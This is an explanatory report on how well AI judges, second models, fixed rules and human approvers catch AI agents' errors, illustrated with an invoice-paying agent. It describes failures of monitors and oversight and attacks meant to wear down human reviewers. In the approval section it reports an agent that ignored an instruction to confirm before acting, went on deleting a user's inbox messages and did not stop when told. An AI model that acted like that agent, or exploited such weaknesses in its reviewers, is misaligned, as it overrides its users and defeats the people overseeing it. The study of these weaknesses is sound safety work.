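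On programming problems, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 (95% interval 17 to 25), compared with 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the three Gemma models had ratios close to 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can have a high ratio without making many mistakes about its own programs if it makes very few about other models' programs. A developer who looked only at GPT-5's accuracy would miss that its mistakes fall disproportionately on its own code. The effect was much weaker on simple writing instructions, where it was statistically clear for only two of the 12 models.

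Since GPT-5 writes good programs, the faults that remain may be hard for anyone to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still around 14 in the two most difficult groups, so difficulty explains only part of the ratio. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the most difficult group, which looks much more like the confusion that Roytburg and colleagues describe.

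The bias can also affect subjective grading. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 too high, after adjusting for its general leniency. The scores were compared with a majority vote of five other models, because code cannot verify whether advice to a patient is well put.

These results contradict those of Roytburg and colleagues less than the headline numbers suggest. Pombal and colleagues tested newer models and used a coarser control, which compares groups of programs, whereas Roytburg and colleagues match individual questions. In both studies, the effect varies greatly between models. A company therefore can't tell whether a model favours its own work without testing that model on the kind of work it will review.

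### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A model may also fail to correct itself because it never rechecks its answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the researcher inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the user's mistake but not the one in its own reply, the reason can't be that it doesn't know the arithmetic.

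Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of mistakes in the user's message but 28.4% of the same mistakes in its own reply has a blind spot of 64.5%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was also 64.5%, on mistakes ranging from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. The blind spot was somewhat smaller in two closed models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

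The likely cause is the training data. People who write example answers hand in finished work, so the examples rarely show anyone noticing and correcting a mistake. In the ordinary training collections that Tsui examined, the median answer contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could already recognise most of these mistakes. A short round of extra training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

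One weakness of the comparison is that the speaker and the position in the conversation always change together. A model has to reply to a user's message, so correcting a mistake there is natural, but it can simply stop after a mistake in its own reply. Tsui accepts this and so makes a claim about conversational role, not authorship. The models were also not asked to check anything, so the 64.5% describes how rarely they correct themselves unprompted. It is weaker evidence about reviewers, which have to give a verdict, as the models did in Khullar and colleagues' tests.

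The figure is also old and hard to update, because the test requires inserting words into the model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026), which tries to explain the effect mathematically, still cites the average from the original 14 models. Many current models reason before they answer. Their blind spot is probably smaller, because in Tsui's tests several reasoning models most often responded to a planted mistake with a word like "wait".

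A strong model can have a smaller blind spot and still be poor at finding its remaining errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reviews recent work on self-correction and cites Li's (2026) finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. A strong model already avoids the easy mistakes, so the mistakes it still makes are the hardest for it to see.

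### What a fresh context changes

A fresh context removes most of the effect of position. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings recovered when they moved a patch out of the model's own reply, even when the patch was identified as the model's own. The blind spot should shrink too, because the model now receives the mistake as text to examine. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends separate sessions for writing and reviewing on these grounds, but it doesn't measure the blind spot directly, so the claim that it shrinks remains a reasonable guess.

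Starting a new conversation does not by itself reduce a model's preference for its own answers. Roytburg, Yang, Pombal and their colleagues all gave the judge finished answers to assess, without asking it to continue the conversation that had produced them, so any self-preference they found occurred in a fresh context. Comparing answers on separate qualities does reduce self-preference for some models.

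A fresh context also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. At that rate, the invoice agent's model would find one or two of its 20 bad payments in a fresh context. The true number could be higher, since nobody had told the models to look for errors, and the near-perfect fresh ratings in the coding test show that a second look can work very well. But a patch contains most of what a reviewer needs to judge it, while a payment to a new account doesn't show whose account it is.

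The company can measure how much of the problem remains. It could collect past payments that an accountant has already judged good or bad, some proposed by this agent and some by another system or a person, and have the model review them all in fresh contexts. If the two sets are about equally difficult and the model misses a clearly higher share of the agent's own bad payments, a fresh context isn't enough. If the model misses many bad payments in both sets, it is a poor reviewer of invoices.

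## Whether a different model is an independent check

If the invoice agent's own model is a poor judge of its payments, the company could have another vendor's model review them instead. The company would be relying on the two models to make different mistakes, which a change of vendor doesn't guarantee. Two reviewers are *independent* if knowing that one missed a bad payment doesn't help predict whether the other will miss it too. The company can establish this only by comparing the two reviewers' errors on the same cases.

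### How often both reviewers miss

Suppose the company blocks a payment if either reviewer flags it, so a bad payment gets through only when both miss it. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be their miss rates and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share of bad payments that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the share that two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra overlap. With a miss rate of 17% for each reviewer, the results are:

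| Correlation | Bad payments that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% |
| 1 | 17.0% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only about two fifths of what the first one misses. At a correlation of 1, it catches none of them. Shared training can cause this correlation, but so can bad payments that are hard for anyone to spot, and the company loses the money in both cases.

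A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of good payments, together they could stop up to 10%.

### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

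On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement between two models by only about 2 percentage points after accounting for accuracy. Agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared base architecture each added about 7 points, more than accuracy did. Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

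Random guessing is a weak baseline, since many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Some official answers may also be wrong, in which case good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula for joint misses, because it describes which wrong answer two models give, not how often both are wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for accuracy more directly. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look similar even if they are independent. The paper's measure, CAPA, uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines its two terms differently. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer, and expected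 agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree.

In one study, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model gave a small Qwen model 71% and a large Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

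Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A company that buys the two best models on the market may therefore not get an independent check, though the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and models from 2024 or earlier.

Follow-up studies in 2026 measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.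 If two payment reviewers each missed 17% of bad payments and their errors had the same correlation, both would miss the same 8.4% of bad payments, almost three times the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For *k* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. On all three collections of sentence pairs, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel's majority vote. People often disagree about such sentences, so some "errors" are defensible readings that the models share. Still, Kohli found a similar result, the equivalent of 2.0 independent judges, when the models chose between two chatbot answers.

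Other panels also give fewer independent votes than they have judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges gave about two independent votes on the same kind of sentence task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Errors in that study were more correlated between two judges that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39) than between the average pair of different models (0.24). Using a different model therefore reduces the correlation, but much of it remains.

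The same is true of programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems, then combined several programs for each problem. Combinations from different models achieved about 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have produced, compared with less than 30% for combinations from a single model.

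### Preference leakage

Models with unrelated names can also be related, because developers often train a new model on answers that an existing model wrote. *Preference leakage* is a judge's tendency to favour models that learned from its own output or a related model's output.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. These copies, called students, answered questions from two benchmarks, and the three original models judged which student did better.

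The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favor their own students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that average. The score is the average of this excess for the two judges, each measured on its own student.

| Judges | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
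|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. Because each score combines two judges, it doesn't show whether Gemini's preference was unusually strong or GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences.

The bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. For the first pair in the table, the score with Mistral students fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All these judges came from the same two vendors, so a judge's vendor was a poor predictor of the amount of bias.

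The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the three sets of students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the training had evidently left traces in the writing. In another test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The effect was weakest on mathematics and stronger on subjective tasks such as writing, so it probably matters less for a reviewer that approves payments than for one that ranks reports or explanations. But if one vendor trains its reviewer on another vendor's output, the two models are related, and a customer usually cannot find out.

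### What a change of vendor leaves the same

Two models with completely different training can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. The examples from the invoice system are invented.

| What the reviewers share | Example | Would a different vendor help? |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading input | A fraudster has got a false account number into the supplier database, and both reviewers trust it | No |
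| Missing context | Neither reviewer receives the original invoice, so neither can see that the agent misread it | No |
| A written policy | The policy tells both to check the amount and order number but never mentions bank details | Only if the new model looks beyond the policy |
| Habits from training | Both treat "sort out this invoice" as permission to pay a new account | Perhaps |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar examples from software. Models from different families can follow the same leading instructions or overlook the same missing information about a project. When they do, their agreement mostly reflects the instructions and information the developer gave them.

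*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of using a different model from the effect of using different data. Agents proposed changes to simulated computer systems, such as restarting a job or altering someone's access. A change went ahead only if two reviews approved it. The second review used either the same model as the first or a different one, and either the same data source or a separately maintained copy. In many cases, the shared data was out of date.

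| Unsafe changes approved | Same data source | Separate data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Using a separate data source lowered the approval rate for unsafe changes by about 41 percentage points, while using a different model lowered it by about 11. Even that 11-point drop may overstate the value of combining models. Phi-4-mini, the second model, approved 63.6% of unsafe changes when it was the only reviewer of the shared data. Also requiring approval from Qwen3-4B reduced this only to 62.9%, whereas two independent reviewers with the same error rates would both have approved about 48%.

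The absolute rates don't apply to commercial reviewers, because both models were very small and the researchers chose how often the data would be out of date. A separate source helps only if it is correct and the reviewer can use it. When every source was out of date, even the best combination approved 41.4% of unsafe changes. In a test on financial questions, the benefit disappeared because the models were too weak to judge the answers, and one rejected them all.

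Reviewers can also mislead one another. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six reviewers from different model families received the same message with a wrong label. Their average false-alarm rate rose to 87.5%, and the majority vote was wrong on every harmless case. Pressure to approve had a much smaller effect. The company should still have each reviewer reach its verdict before seeing any others.

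### A strong relative or a weaker outsider

A company may have to choose between a strong reviewer that is closely related to its agent and a weaker one that isn't. It can use the formula for joint misses to calculate how much less accurate the unrelated reviewer can be and still be the better choice. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

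Suppose these correlations also hold for the bad payments that reviewers miss, and the first reviewer misses 17% of them. If a second reviewer from the same family also misses 17%, 10.4% will get past both. If the second reviewer has the same miss rate but comes from another family, 7.7% will. The reviewer from another family could miss about 27% on its own, and the pair would still let through no more bad payments than the same-family pair. If it misses half, the same-family reviewer is the better choice.

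In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 open models to test related and unrelated reviewers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the reviewer had accepted it. This gain was largest when models reviewed other families' answers and smallest when they reviewed their own. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled the answers it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were better at reviewing other families' work but no better at improving their own.

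Part of this advantage may arise because a strong model that reviews other families sees many answers from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to catch. Reviewers helped most with mathematics and logic, and less where checking an answer required the same knowledge as producing it.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using more recent models. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in fresh sessions. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

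This result may reflect GPT-5.4's strength as a reviewer rather than a benefit from using a different model. GPT-5.4's review found 64 of the 150 errors, while Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29. The mixed pair did not significantly outperform two GPT-5.4 reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, had a lower F1 score than Claude in a fresh session, so being unrelated to Claude did not make up for its weaker reviewing when it worked alone.

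The mixed pair was also far from independent. Both reviewers missed the same 65 errors (43%), compared with the 36% expected if their misses were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.31, close to the average between families in *SynthAVE*. Song's results need replication, since he is the only author and can't check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. The software that matched findings to errors may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because many of its reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

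A weak reviewer can be more useful in a group. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* reports that replacing some of the strongest judges with weaker, less similar ones improved a panel's accuracy. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), people caught 50% of the bugs in a benchmark, the best AI reviewer caught 71.9%, and together they caught 82.1%. The 50% figure reflects how the researchers selected the bugs, not human skill. But the combined result implies that the correlation between human and AI misses was only about 0.17.

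For the invoice agent, the company can compare candidates directly by giving each one the same set of known bad payments and counting how many both it and the existing reviewer miss. The company should also check how many good payments the pair would block. A hundred bad payments would give only a rough estimate. If both reviewers missed the same nine, the 95% interval for the share they both miss would run from about 5% to 16%.

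### Checks that are not models

Fixed rules, tests and spending limits don't misread a request or learn from another model's answers, so they can miss different cases than a model does, even when they are less capable. Suppose the first reviewer misses 17% of bad payments, and a rule misses half of all bad payments for unrelated reasons. Together they miss 8.5%, about the same as two models that each miss 17% and have the correlation Kohli measured.

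Zheng, Li and colleagues tested both kinds of check on a working database, with 216 runs for each arrangement.

| Check before the change | Unsafe changes made | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Two models, same data source | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one with a separate source | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Database rule covering some conditions | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Database rule covering every condition | 0% | 81.0% |

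The full rule resulted in no unsafe changes, though with this many runs the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. The agents also finished far more work under the rule than when models judged their proposals, because the models rejected many good ones.

The database rule also had an advantage in timing. In 36 of the runs, the data changed after the reviewers had read it but before the agent acted. Every arrangement that relied only on models made the same 12 unsafe changes. The database rule checked the conditions as part of the change itself, so nothing could alter them between the check and the change. The invoice company could use a similar rule to reject a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number, even if two agents submitted the payments at almost the same time.

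The partial rule did worse than either pair of models because it left out some conditions, such as whether someone had withdrawn approval. But an engineer can read a rule and work out what it will miss, which is much harder with a model. If a rule can express every condition that makes an action safe, it is the better check. A rule can't decide whether an unusual invoice is genuine, so the company may still want a model for that.

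Rules and tests can also share errors with the agent, for example when a rule relies on a figure that the agent misread. If one model writes both a program and its tests, both may contain the same mistake about the requirements.

A spending limit works differently because it doesn't have to identify the bad payment. If the bank refuses to send more than $10,000 a day to new accounts, the company can't lose more than that through them in a day, even if a fraudster deceives every model in the system. This works only if the agent can't raise the limit. A phone call to confirm each new account would add information that neither model had.

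## Human approval and how well it works

The value of human approval depends heavily on what the person sees and does. A member of the finance staff who phones Ashdown about its new bank account is checking the payment. Clicking "approve" on a screen that shows only an amount and an account number also counts as human approval, but it may add nothing.

### Five ways to involve a person

The main designs differ in when the person gets involved and in what happens if that person does nothing.

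| Design | What the person sees | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | One proposed payment | Before each payment | The agent waits |
| Approval of a plan | A list of the payments the agent intends to make | Before the run | The agent doesn't start |
| Escalation | Only the payments that a rule or a reviewer model flagged | Before each flagged payment | Flagged payments wait, and the rest go out |
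| Supervision with power to stop | A live view of what the agent is doing | During the run | The agent carries on |
| Audit of a sample | A random selection of completed payments | Days or weeks later | The payments stand |

The last column matters because people get distracted. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had participants watch OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, work through pages designed to manipulate the user. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, so anyone who looked away for a minute would have approved everything that happened in that time.

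A plan is quicker to review than a long series of actions, but the person approves it before the agent has found out the details. Someone might approve a plan to "pay the twelve invoices due on Friday" without knowing that one of them lists a new bank account. The agent should therefore have to ask for approval again when a step departs from the plan. The person may also need more options than yes and no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets the person change the details of an action or add information before it runs. An accountant could use return of control to correct an order number instead of rejecting the payment.

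Supervision requires a stop button that works. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. Because an agent may also ignore an instruction to stop, the button should cut off its access to the mailbox or the payment system. Even then, the person has to press the button before the agent deletes the messages or sends the money.

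Escalation makes the best use of a person's time, but it lets a bad payment through whenever that person approves it by mistake. If the reviewer model flags a share *r* of bad payments, and the person rejects a share *h* of the bad ones they receive, the design stops a share *r·h* of all bad payments. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, the reviewer flagged 16 of the 20 bad ones. An accountant who rejects 90% of those stops about 14, and one who rejects half stops 8. Blocking every flagged payment would stop all 16, but it would also stop 49 good ones, which the accountant is there to release.

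### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest test of having people approve every action in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

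The published figures are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than auto mode alone, so the testers were close to useless as a second check on this classifier. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

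Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

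Several things limit what other companies can conclude from the 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to support a change it had already decided to make. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command could not have harmed them. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. It compares auto mode with people who had little reason to read closely, not with careful experts.

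### Data from real use

In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that the company reported in March. The high rate is consistent with people approving prompts without checking them carefully, but it doesn't show this on its own. If one action in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and involve things users have opinions on. But users also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

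Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

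This comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, harmful sessions would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Users also choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The grader may also treat vague requests as consent, as the classifier does, and so miss some of the harm that auto mode allowed.

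### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention as requests for approval accumulate. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts, and skipping the review when short of time. The paper warns software makers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically. The user may just have wanted to get on with the work.

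Badly written approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so even a careful user who sees only that line can't make a good decision.

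Clearer prompts may help. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Every prompt described the assistant's action in ordinary language. Seven of the 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

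The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Yan's sessions were short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave people reason to stay alert. The actions were also milder, and some participants may have wanted them. For example, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Leaving that action out raises the share blocked to about 68%.

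For a second group in Yan's study, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It escalated all seven overreach actions and three that the task required, which left people with 10 prompts to answer instead of 18. They still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer prompts didn't make them stricter, at least over such a short session.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the overreach. Rules protect people from their own inattention only if some are set to "never". Yan worked alone, without an ethics review, and added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the result needs replication.

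Sending more cases to a person can reduce safety, because the person's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, though it didn't test any real people. As an invented example, suppose the invoice company has 3 bad payments a day. One reviewer model flags 20 payments a day, including 2 of the bad ones. An accountant has time to read all 20 and rejects 80% of the bad ones among them, which stops 1.6 bad payments a day on average. A stricter reviewer model flags 300 a day, including all 3 bad ones, but the accountant now skims and rejects only 30% of the bad ones, which stops an average of 0.9 a day.

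An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear down human reviewers or give them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a fraudster could send dozens of odd but genuine-looking queries before the one meant to carry out the fraud.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. It can affect the first case of the day as easily as the hundredth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, based on older research in aviation and similar work: people overlook problems the system didn't flag, and they follow its incorrect advice. At the invoice company, an accountant might skim an invoice because the reviewer model passed it, or release one because the model wrote "matches order 7136".

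Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and the first ten were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Most working AI tools are also right at first, which gives their users the same reason to trust them.

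Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models diagnosed six written cases. All of them could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If the whole difference came from those three cases, their scores on them were about 28 points lower on average.

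*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a follow-up trial with 72 doctors. Some doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation. Ratings from three other models determined its colour. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both trials are preprints. The traffic light will give false reassurance whenever the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, and models often share mistakes.

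The effort required to accept or reject an AI's suggestion also affects how people review it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Those people accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). A company that fears missed errors more than false alarms should still avoid making it harder to reject a suggestion than to accept it.

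A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only £0.75. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. The kind of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. An accountant with the original invoice would therefore have a good chance of noticing 7136 in place of 7163, but a worse chance of noticing that a payment breaks a clause in the contract.

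### People and AI critics together

If people and models make different mistakes, a team of both should do better than either alone. OpenAI tested this early on with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 it trained to critique code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

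Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. In the terms used for the invoice reviewer, people improved precision, while recall stayed about the same. This helps if false alarms are the problem, but it doesn't protect a company from errors the model misses.

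Later experiments looked for ways to help people catch what the model misses. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

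Help from the AI raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, but only when people saw the search results and quotations it had found without its conclusion. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the AI's opinion made them less accurate.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a much wider range of tasks, including ones with deceptive answers and unsafe plans by agents. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items and the main AI model on 65.3%, but at least one of the two, group or model, was right on 78.0%. Errors were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between two models (0.60), so a person can be a more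 independent check than a second vendor's model.

People corrected fewer of the model's errors when AI helped them. In one version, the model offered three possible answers with a short reason for each. On the items the model got wrong when working alone, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount with a different form of help from a different model. Groups without help also correctly identified more of the detailed unsafe plans (89.7%) than groups with the two kinds of help (81.2% and 84.9%). These comparisons are observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

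Shi and colleagues also failed to send the right items to people. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, and even the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using only people or only AI, whichever was better. The confidence scores most likely explain why this result differs from Google DeepMind's. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times per sentence, which gave a fairly reliable measure of its uncertainty. In the later study, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Sending people the cases a model is unsure about works if the model is unsure when it is wrong, and a company has to measure that on its own data.

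### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. The article mentions automation bias by name and requires the design to help overseers stay aware of it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

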